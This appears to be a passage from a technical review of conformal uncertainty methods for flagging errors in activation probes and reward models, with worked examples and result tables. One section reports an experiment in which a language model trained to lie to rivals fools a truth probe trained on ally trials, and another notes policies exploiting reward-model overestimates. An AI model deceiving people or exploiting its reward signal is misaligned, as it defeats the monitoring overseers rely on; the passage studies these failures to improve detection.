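The familiar activation (1, 0) and the unfamiliar (0, 3) have the same score, but the interval for (0, 3) is 1.8 times as wide. The activation (3, 0) is as far from its nearest training example as (0, 3) is, yet its interval is hardly wider than the one for (1, 0), because the formula assumes a linear relationship and 98 examples are enough to measure the slope along the first axis accurately. If the relationship stops being linear beyond the training data, the interval for (3, 0) will be too narrow.

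The choice of λ can change which inputs get flagged. In the example, (0, 1) has higher leverage than (3, 0) when λ is below 10 and lower leverage when λ is above 10. Miao and Ungar follow the usual practice of choosing the λ that gives the best predictions on validation data, but that value may not give the best ranking of errors.

### How much do the widths vary?

Leverage varies little when training data are plentiful. Its average over the training activations is at most the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.01, and a leverage of 0.01 raises σ by only half a per cent. Ordinary inputs then have intervals of almost the same width, and only activations in very unusual directions have noticeably wider ones.

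In *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Fadnavis (2026) tested intervals scaled by √(1 + leverage). On simulated data with equal noise everywhere, the scaling reduced the gap in coverage across levels of leverage from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1. The table gives the coverage gap between high-leverage and low-leverage inputs on two real data sets.

| Difficulty estimate | CPU activity | Diabetes |
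|---|---|---|
| constant | 18.9 points | 6.1 points |
| leverage | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |
| residual model | 8.4 points | 7.8 points |
| leverage and residual model | 7.5 points | 6.7 points |

Leverage alone barely helped on the CPU data, where the error evidently varied for reasons unrelated to leverage. Fadnavis recommends the method when the ratio of the leverages' standard deviation to their mean exceeds 1. This ratio was 2.96 for the CPU data and 0.67 for the diabetes data, so the method met the criterion only on the data set where leverage helped less. This is probably because σ depends on 1 + leverage, so if all the leverages are tiny, even large relative differences between them barely change the widths.

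Fadnavis also applied leverage to the last-layer features of a small neural network, which is the closest of these tests to a probe. The coverage gap shrank there too, but the data were simulated, and coverage doesn't show whether the widest intervals had the largest errors.

The formula also assumes that label noise is the same for every input. It varies for Miao and Ungar's probes, because a share measured from 50 answers has a standard error of 0.07 when the true share is 0.5 and 0.02 when it is 0.98. The full version of CLAPS learns a noise variance for each input and gives noisy training examples less influence on the leverage term. Kim and colleagues report modest gains over intervals based on the noise variance alone. As training data accumulate, the leverage term shrinks towards zero and the two kinds of interval converge.

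### Wrong scores on familiar activations

Like the Bayesian head's uncertainty in *RewardUQ*, the leverage for a given λ depends on the activations and not on the labels. This matters when a probe for truth has learned a proxy, some other feature that matched the label throughout training.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes whether a statement is true and the other encodes a proxy, such as whether the prompt asks for the answer "true". The two agree in all 100 training examples. True statements are labelled 1 and false ones −1, with 50 of each, and λ = 1. The table gives the probe's output for new statements that are true.

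| Size of truth feature | Size of proxy feature | Do they agree? | Score | σ/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 1 | yes | 0.99 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | no | −0.97 | 1.02 |

When the two features are equally strong, a statement on which they disagree has an activation in a direction that never occurred in training. The interval becomes 72% wider, but the score of zero already indicates neither true nor false. When the proxy is ten times stronger, ridge regression puts nearly all the weight on it. A true statement with a misleading proxy then has the activation (0.1, −1), which is almost the same as (−0.1, −1), the activation of a false statement of the kind seen in training. The score is wrong by almost 2, but the interval is only 2% wider.

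*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a proxy coincides with the truth on some trials. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model must report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so training a probe for one on ally trials is identical to training a probe for the other.

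Gemma-2-9B had learned from rewards to give the false answer on every rival trial in the test. A truth probe trained only on ally trials ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006 averaged over three training runs of the model. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, although it had about twice as many training examples. In two other models, which always gave rivals the same answer, the ranking did not reverse, and the ally-trained probe scored 0.815 and 0.969.

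Testing on more ally trials doesn't reveal the problem. For Llama-3.1-8B with instructions to deceive rivals, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probe that failed had been trained under the same system prompt as the test trials, and the better one under a different prompt. The test activations were therefore probably closer to the training data of the probe that failed. If so, choosing the probe with lower leverage would have meant choosing the wrong one.

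Jayabahu did not compute intervals or leverages, so this is an inference. The word "rival" might shift the activations in a new direction and raise σ, as in the second row of the table. Calibrating on ally trials would not help, because the errors there are small and q̂ would be small too. Calibrating on rival trials requires labels for them, which could be used to train the better probe instead.

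### True-or-false labels

When the only labels are 0 and 1, all that matters about an interval is which of them it contains. For a score of 0.7, an interval with a half-width below 0.3 contains neither label, so it is certain to miss. From 0.3 up to 0.7 it contains only the label 1, and from 0.7 it contains both, which means only that the probe is inconclusive. A limit on width would never flag the intervals that contain neither label, because they are the narrowest.

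Probe researchers therefore tend to use conformal label sets or thresholds. Label sets usually replace the normalised score with 1 minus the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Let q̂ be the calibrated quantile of these values. The set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. If q̂ is 0.6, the set contains both labels when the probability of "true" is between 0.4 and 0.6. If q̂ is 0.3, the set is empty when that probability is between 0.3 and 0.7.

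In both cases the set depends only on the probability, so two statements with the same probability get the same set, however unfamiliar one of the activations is. Their normalised intervals can differ. With a score of 0.8 and q̂ = 2, an activation with σ = 0.3 has a half-width of 0.6, so the interval includes only "true". With σ = 0.5 the half-width is 1.0, and the interval includes both labels.

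*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses another flag that depends only on the score. Its probes detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to significant harm. The conversations with scores nearest the median go to a larger model for a second assessment. The paper uses the median rather than 0.5 because the probe's probabilities are not well calibrated. For the same computing budget, the combination did better than either the probe or the larger model alone. But a dangerous conversation with a very low score is far from the median, so it never gets the second assessment.

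### Ignorance and ambiguity

A probability near 0.5 can come from an ambiguous label or from a lack of similar training examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is vague. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears it called a "blicket" may be just as unsure whether an olive on a tree is a blicket, but because they have seen too few examples.

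A Gaussian process probe is a probability distribution over many possible linear probes. Each linear probe gives the new activation a probability of a positive label. If the label is ambiguous and there are many similar examples, these probabilities cluster around 0.5. If there are few similar examples, the probabilities spread out, perhaps with some near 0 and others near 1, but they can still average 0.5. The spread of the probes' outputs before they are converted to probabilities depends mainly on where the training activations lie, much as leverage does.

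The experiments used image models. In one, the researchers made a concept ambiguous by randomly changing half its positive labels to negative. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the data, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples. Its members also agreed with each other more when there were two examples than when there were more, although less evidence should make them disagree more. The Gaussian process probe's estimates moved towards 0.5 and became more certain as examples were added. The ensemble's results are a reason to be careful about using ensemble spread as σ for probes with very little training data.

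The same probes distinguished familiar images from random noise about as well as the best specialised method for each task. But random noise is much easier to recognise than a plausible question from a new subject. These probes also have no conformal calibration. CLAPS is conformally calibrated and also estimates noise and ignorance separately, but it adds the two variances before computing the width. A developer would have to look at the two terms separately to find out why an interval is wide.

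### Probes that abstain

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trained linear probes to predict a language model's behavior before it generated any text. In the main experiment, the probe read one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the prompt and predicted the answer the model would reach after writing out its reasoning. If the probe's confidence was above a threshold, its prediction replaced the model's answer. Otherwise the model continued as normal.

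Ashok and May describe the probes as conformal, but they set the threshold at the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data were right. This rule has no correction for sample size, so the usual conformal guarantee doesn't apply. In a test of predicting whether the model would produce correctly formatted output, accuracy above the threshold fell to 84% on one data set.

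On 27 text classification data sets, the probes reduced the computation needed to generate answers by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. They were also more than 90% accurate when they predicted whether the model would refuse a request or decline to answer a question. They made predictions for 83% of the inputs in a set of harmful and harmless requests, but for only about 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and abstained on the rest. Abstention can therefore separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones when the test data resemble the validation data.

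The results on unfamiliar data are less encouraging. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated the probes on other data sets for the same kind of task, the average saving rose to 81% and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3%. The saving comes from inputs on which the probe doesn't abstain, so the probes seem to have abstained less often on unfamiliar data, even though they were less accurate there. The comparison is rough because the 81% covers only multiple-choice and sentiment tasks. In another test, probes given only the first quarter of a question were close to random, yet slightly more confident than probes given all of it.

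The probes also failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that predicting this requires knowledge the model lacks. Miao and Ungar did predict accuracy from similar activations, so the failure may depend on the questions or the probe's training.

### Probes on a new task

Probes that predict whether an answer is correct often fail on a new kind of question. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven data sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions, but poorly between most other pairs of data sets. Most pairs of probes had nearly perpendicular weight vectors, and pairs with more similar weights transferred better (correlation 0.59).

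More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A more complex model, which sent each input to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

Azizian and colleagues then tested whether calibrated thresholds could at least limit the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the probe accepts as correct. They again left one task out of training and tried to keep the rate on that task below 0.3. The table compares the probe's default threshold with a conformal threshold and a variant designed for new tasks.

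| Threshold | Average false positive rate | 80th percentile of false positive rate | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| standard conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The standard conformal threshold improved both the average false positive rate and the average recall. Raising the threshold on a single task lowers both rates, so calibration must have raised it for some tasks and lowered it for others. The average false positive rate of 0.25 meets the target, but the 80th percentile is 0.47, so the rate was far above the target on some tasks. The multi-task version was much safer, but it accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers.

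None of these thresholds changes how the probe ranks the answers within a task. Accepting answers at random would make recall equal to the false positive rate. Recall exceeds the false positive rate by 0.18 with the default threshold, 0.31 with the standard conformal one and 0.15 with the multi-task one. The multi-task threshold's low false positive rate therefore comes from accepting very few answers, not from separating right and wrong answers better.

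A leverage-based σ might be better at detecting a new task. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, but the factual question sets partly overlapped, and probes transferred well between them. An activation from an isolated cluster could have high leverage and therefore a wide interval. However, such maps distort distances, and Azizian and colleagues did not measure leverage. If σ rose for the whole cluster, it would flag right and wrong answers alike, so it would warn about the task without identifying individual errors.

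Other information inside a language model may remain more reliable on new subjects. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) sample many answers to a question and build a conformal set of plausible ones, without training a probe. Each answer's score gives equal weight to how often the answer appears in the samples and to how much the question raises its probability, summed over the model's layers.

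The sets were calibrated on one academic subject and tested on another. Compared with an earlier method, the share of sets without a correct answer fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, averaged over five language models, and the average size fell from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The gains were much smaller when calibration and test questions came from the same medical data set. The main results are about coverage and set size, and don't show whether the questions with large sets are the ones the model gets wrong.

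Rescaling the internal half of the score within each question also limits its use as a warning. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, so three answers with raw values of 10, 8 and 2 get the same scores (1, 0.75 and 0) as three with values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. If an unfamiliar question lowers all the values in proportion, the internal half of the score doesn't change, and only the answer frequencies can make the set larger.

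## Is it better to predict the error itself?

A model that learns from a predictor's observed errors can find failures that estimates of label noise or ensemble spread miss. It has much less advantage over a normalised interval whose σ is a residual model, because that model also learns from observed errors. Predicting the error helps most when the developer has fixed an error tolerance in advance and wants to limit how many accepted scores have errors above it.

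### How Locus works

Locus, the method that Barreto and colleagues published in March 2026, works with any loss that is a single number, such as the absolute error. It leaves the predictor unchanged.

1. Compute the predictor's loss on labelled examples kept out of its training, and divide these examples into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a model that predicts the whole distribution of the loss from the input.
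3. For each example in the second half, compute the share of its predicted distribution that lies at or below its actual loss. Take the k-th smallest share, with the same k as before, and call it t.
4. For a new input x, report U(x), the t-quantile of the predicted distribution. Flag x if U(x) exceeds the tolerance τ.

With α = 0.1, t is close to 0.9 if the predicted distributions are right. If they underestimate the losses, the actual losses lie far out in the upper tails, and t might rise to 0.97. In both cases the loss on a new input is at most U(x) with probability at least 90%, averaged over all inputs.

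For absolute errors, f(x) ± U(x) is therefore a conformal interval, and essentially the one EPICSCORE builds. Locus adds a flagging rule and allows other losses. For a reward model, the loss could count only overestimates, since a policy exploits those.

Barreto and colleagues illustrate the method by fitting a straight line and a nearest-neighbour model to the same curved data. In some regions the labels have little noise but the line is far from the curve. A flag based on the true standard deviation of the labels misses these errors and marks the same inputs for both predictors. U(x) depends on the predictor and is high where the line fits badly.

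They also give an example in which a random forest predicted a price of $337,830 for a house that sold for $150,000. The estimated standard deviation of the price was only about $17,000, but U(x) was about $189,000, slightly more than the actual error.

Label variance is the right quantity to use if the predictor is perfect. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) cites a proof that, for squared error, the best rule in that case accepts the inputs with the lowest variance. But label variance doesn't capture the bias of a reward model that overrates long answers. Variance is also hard to estimate, and *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) reports that estimates are often too small.

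### Results on 13 data sets

In the earlier comparison, about 30% of all errors were large and each method aimed to accept 70% of inputs. The table gives the median share of accepted inputs that had large errors over 30 runs, for five of the data sets. The Locus columns differ in the model that predicts the loss, either Bayesian regression trees or a neural network with dropout.

| Data set | Outlier score | Label variance | Locus, trees | Locus, dropout | Share accepted by label variance |
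|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wave farms | 34.8% | 23.0% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 88% |
| medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 79% |
| house prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.8% | 19.2% | 81% |
| power plant output | 28.9% | 29.7% | 27.5% | 28.7% | 92% |
| pupils' test results | 29.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% | 28.6% | 73% |

There was hardly any gain for power plants and none for pupils' test results, although Barreto and colleagues describe the gains as substantial on every data set. Cabezas and colleagues had also failed to beat constant-width intervals on the test results, so the inputs in that data set may contain little information about the size of the errors.

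Another problem, shown in the last column, is that the variance method accepted well over 70% of inputs on most data sets. A method that accepts more inputs will usually let through a larger share of bad ones. If the extra inputs were no worse than the ones the variance method flagged, then at an acceptance rate of about 71% its share of large errors would be at least 24% for house prices and 22% for medical spending, still well above Locus. For wave farms the lower limit is only 8%, so unequal acceptance rates could explain all of the largest gain.

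The variance method was also a weak competitor. It estimates the average of Y² and the average of Y with two neural networks, then subtracts the square of the second from the first. But Barreto and colleagues trained the networks to minimise absolute error, which leads the networks to predict medians rather than averages. Where all the likely labels are positive, the median of Y² equals the square of the median of Y, so the estimated variance is zero no matter how noisy the labels are.

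Locus can also raise its predicted losses for inputs far from the labelled examples. This changed the share of large errors by less than two percentage points on every data set. The test inputs came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the adjustment helps on unfamiliar inputs.

### How different is this from a normalised interval?

The experiments did not include a normalised interval with a residual model as a baseline, so they are evidence that learning from errors helps, but not that Locus is better than a normalised interval with a good σ.

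A residual model ranks inputs by their average error, and Locus ranks them by a high quantile of the error. The two rankings agree if the error distributions of all inputs have the same shape and differ only in scale, but otherwise they can disagree. Suppose the score for one response is always off by 1 point, while the score for another is off by 0.2 points with probability 85% and by 4 points with probability 15%. The average errors are 1 and 0.77, so the residual model gives the first response the wider interval. The 90% quantiles are 1 and 4, so Locus ranks the second response higher. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, only the second response's score can have a large error.

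Like a residual model, Locus cannot detect failures that are missing from the labelled data or mistakes that the annotators share.

### When one could correct the score instead

If a second model can predict the errors, it may be possible to remove them. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies this for predictors that give the probability p that a label is true rather than false, as many probes do. This probability implies an estimate of the predictor's squared error, p(1 − p). The paper proves that a second model can substantially improve on this estimate only if the probabilities are miscalibrated for some group of inputs that the second model can identify.

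Suppose a probe returns 0.9 for a group of statements of which only 60% are true. Its own estimate of the squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the actual average is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33.

If an error model predicts a squared error of 0.33 at p = 0.9, the score can be corrected, because only a true share of 60% gives that error. Changing the score to 0.6 would be better than flagging it. The one exception is p = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 for either label and so contains no information about calibration.

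Gollakota and colleagues found in experiments that error models improved more on the predictor's own error estimate when the predictor was worse calibrated across groups. A separate error model is still useful if the developer can't change the probe, or if the error model has information the probe lacks, such as the activations of a stronger language model.

The argument applies only partly to reward models that predict ratings. Such a model can be right on average for every kind of response and still make larger errors on some kinds, because annotators disagree more about them. Correcting the scores wouldn't remove those errors, so those responses still need a flag.

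### Two error rates

Like the interval flags discussed earlier, Locus guarantees that at most a share α of all inputs are both accepted and wrong by more than τ. The error rate among accepted inputs can be higher, up to α divided by the share accepted. With α = 10%, up to 20% of accepted inputs could have large errors if half of all inputs are accepted, and all of them could if only 5% are accepted.

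The distinction matters because the standard rule, which accepts an input if U(x) ≤ τ, can accept very few inputs. In experiments with α = 10%, the dropout version accepted 53% of inputs for wave farms and 33% for medical spending, but the median share accepted was zero on five of the 13 data sets, including power plants and pupils' test results. Where the rule accepted at least a tenth of the inputs, typically 2% to 5% of the accepted inputs had large errors. On concrete strength, where it accepted hardly any, the median share of accepted inputs with large errors was 100%.

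To limit the rate among accepted inputs, Barreto and colleagues use a further validation sample of N labelled examples. For each possible threshold on U(x), let G be the share of the sample that it accepts and H the share that it accepts and that has large errors. They choose the most permissive threshold for which

(H + ε_H) / (G − ε_G)

is at most the tolerated rate, where ε_H and ε_G allow for chance. The true error rate among accepted inputs is then below the tolerated rate with a chosen confidence.

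The allowance is very cautious. With N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, ε_H is 0.22 and ε_G is 0.05. If a threshold accepted 70% of the sample and none of the accepted examples had a large error, the upper limit on the rate of large errors among accepted examples would still be 34%. If 5% of the accepted examples had large errors, it would take about 60,000 validation examples to show that the rate is below 10%.

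A threshold fixed before seeing the validation data requires far fewer examples. If it accepts 700 of the 1,000 examples and 35 of those have large errors, an ordinary binomial calculation puts the true rate of large errors among accepted examples below 7% with 95% confidence. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) avoids the awkward ratio in another way. It assigns each flagged example the value 0 and each accepted example its loss minus the tolerated rate. The average of these values is below zero exactly when the average loss among accepted examples is below the tolerated rate.

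### Conformal selection

Conformal selection starts from the error rate that the developer will tolerate and decides how many inputs to accept. Jin and Candès (2022) developed it in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as choosing promising drug compounds. Ordinary conformal sets are not enough for this. In a data set where only 3% of compounds were active against HIV, they kept those whose 90% conformal set contained only the label "active", and about 80% of these were inactive. The sets had 90% coverage overall, but most contained both labels and so couldn't be wrong.

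For a reward model, the method can select responses whose scores are within the tolerance. It needs a trust score for each response, such as the negative of the predicted loss, from a model fitted to other data.

1. For each new response, count the calibration responses that had large errors and at least as high a trust score. Add 1 and divide by n + 1, where n is the size of the calibration set. This is the response's p-value.
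2. Sort the p-values of all m new responses.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, where α is now the tolerated error rate.
4. Accept the k responses with the smallest p-values and flag the rest.

The p-value estimates the share of all responses that have at least this much trust and a large error. Dividing it by k/m, the share of responses accepted, estimates the rate of large errors among accepted responses. With 499 calibration responses, a batch of 1,000 and α = 5%, the method can accept 800 responses if at most 19 calibration responses have both a large error and at least as much trust as the least trusted of the 800.

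For exchangeable data, the expected share of large errors among accepted responses is at most α, whatever the trust score. With an uninformative score, the method accepts few responses or none. A batch with no accepted responses enters the expectation as an error rate of zero, so if a bad score leads to empty selections in nine batches out of ten, the error rate in the remaining batch can be far above α.

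The method can also accept every score. If 7% of all scores have large errors and the developer tolerates 10%, the method doesn't need to flag any, even if σ or the predicted loss could identify the scores with the largest errors.

Jin and Candès show that, with plenty of data, the method finds as many good candidates as possible if the trust score ranks them by their probability of being good. For a fixed tolerance, the best quantity to predict is therefore the probability that the error exceeds that tolerance, rather than the average error or a quantile.

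### Selecting the outputs of language models

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies this procedure to the outputs of language models. The trust score comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether an output meets a given criterion. For trivia questions, the classifier's inputs included the language model's own assessment of its answer and several measures of how similar 20 sampled answers were to one another.

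With a tolerated error rate of 5%, the method accepted about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat. It accepted almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model that was wrong about half the time. The error rate stayed within the target for both models. Accepting every answer that the language model itself gave a probability of at least 95% led to too many errors and found fewer correct answers.

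A few hundred labelled examples were enough, and going from 500 to 2,000 helped only slightly. The similarity measures based on shared words were the most useful inputs. But an answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the guarantee covers only that criterion.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), Bai and Jin extend selection from right-or-wrong criteria to losses of any size. They give separate methods for limiting two quantities: the loss from accepted inputs averaged over all inputs, which Locus also limits, and the average loss per accepted input. They recommend limiting the first when total errors must stay within a fixed limit, and the second when every accepted group has to be reliable.

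Their method for the former scales the loss L to lie between 0 and 1. From the calibration data, it computes a non-negative number E for the new input such that the average of L × E is at most 1. It accepts the input if E is at least 1/α. The loss from an accepted input is then at most α × L × E, so the loss from accepted inputs, averaged over all inputs, is at most α.

### Guarantees for intervals, label sets and judges

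Interval widths can have a guarantee for accepted inputs too. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, point out that intervals chosen for being short can miss the true value too often. For normalised intervals with a limit t on the half-width, their p-value for an input x is

(1 + number of calibration scores above t/σ(x)) / (n + 1).

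The method applies the same selection steps to these p-values, then widens the selected intervals enough to control the misses while keeping the intervals within the limit. On average, at most a share α of the accepted intervals miss the true value, so at most the same share of accepted scores are off by more than t. The method still ranks inputs by σ, and a bad σ produces some very large normalised scores, which reduce the number of inputs it can accept.

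For probes with conformal label sets, a natural rule is to accept a statement only if its set contains exactly one label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, correct earlier formulas for the error rate of this rule. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the rate among accepted statements is

(α − share of empty sets) / (share of sets with one label),

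if the sets miss exactly a share α of labels. With α = 10%, no empty sets and 40% of sets containing one label, a quarter of the accepted statements are wrong. A calibration set of limited size requires a further allowance for chance.

Similar methods exist for model judges. *SCOPE* (2026) limits a judge's expected error rate, measured against human preferences, on the comparisons it is confident enough to make. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits the error rate at a chosen confidence level, and lets an uncertain judge search the web before it sends the case to a person. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) gives guarantees for the prediction sets of accepted inputs, but leaves regression to future work.

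A method that accepts nothing satisfies any of these guarantees. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, where a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one, so they also report the share of inputs passed on. Tests of flags should likewise report the share of scores flagged.

### A worked example with a fixed budget

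Suppose a developer has 10,000 new responses and can pay for 2,000 human ratings. The developer uses half the ratings to fit and calibrate the flag on a random sample of earlier responses, and the other half to check flagged responses. An error above 1.5 points counts as large. There are four kinds of new responses.

| Kind | Number | Average error | 90% quantile of error | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
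| ordinary | 8,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 |
| disputed | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20 |
| code | 500 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 125 |
| long but empty | 500 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 450 |

Annotators disagree about the disputed responses, and label noise is equally low for the other kinds of response. The reward model misses a serious bug in a quarter of the code responses and overrates nearly all of the long ones. Assume each method learns its own quantity correctly for each kind but can't tell responses of the same kind apart. The selection method uses the predicted 90% quantile as its score, and its results assume a large calibration set.

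| Flag | Responses flagged | Large errors caught, out of 675 | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% |
| width, σ from label noise | 1,000 | 20 | 7.3% |
| width, σ from a residual model | 1,000 | 460 | 2.4% |
| predicted 90% quantile of the error | 1,000 | 575 | 1.1% |
| selection, 10% tolerated | 0 | 0 | 6.8% |
| selection, 5% tolerated | 206 | 185 | 5.0% |
| selection, 2% tolerated | 652 | 488 | 2.0% |

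The choice of σ matters more here than the choice between width and predicted loss. Intervals with σ based on label noise flag the disputed responses and catch fewer large errors than random flags. Basing σ on a residual model instead catches 440 more large errors, and predicting the quantile catches another 115 because it ranks the code above the disputed responses.

That last gain depends on how common the bugs are. If only one code response in twelve had a serious bug, the 90% quantile for code would drop below that for disputed responses, and Locus would wrongly flag the disputed responses instead. A model that predicts the probability of a large error would still rank code first.

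Selection uses the same ranking as the predicted quantile, so it catches the same errors for the same number of flags. Its advantage is that it chooses how many responses to flag. If the developer tolerates a 2% error rate among trusted responses, selection would leave 348 of the 1,000 paid checks unused. With label noise as the score and a 5% tolerance, it would flag almost all 10,000 responses, because no group of trusted responses has a low enough error rate. That is ten times what the developer can afford to check, but it would show that the score is useless, which a fixed quota of flags would not.

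The 1,000 ratings for building the flag are barely enough. If half are used for fitting, that half includes about 25 code responses, and only about six of those have large errors. The other half is used to calibrate the selection. If large errors are tolerated in 2% of trusted responses, the cut-off depends on only about nine large errors among the trusted calibration responses, so the number of flags would vary considerably between calibration sets. Flagging the widest tenth of intervals needs no calibration, so a developer with a fixed number of checks could use all 1,000 ratings to fit the error model.
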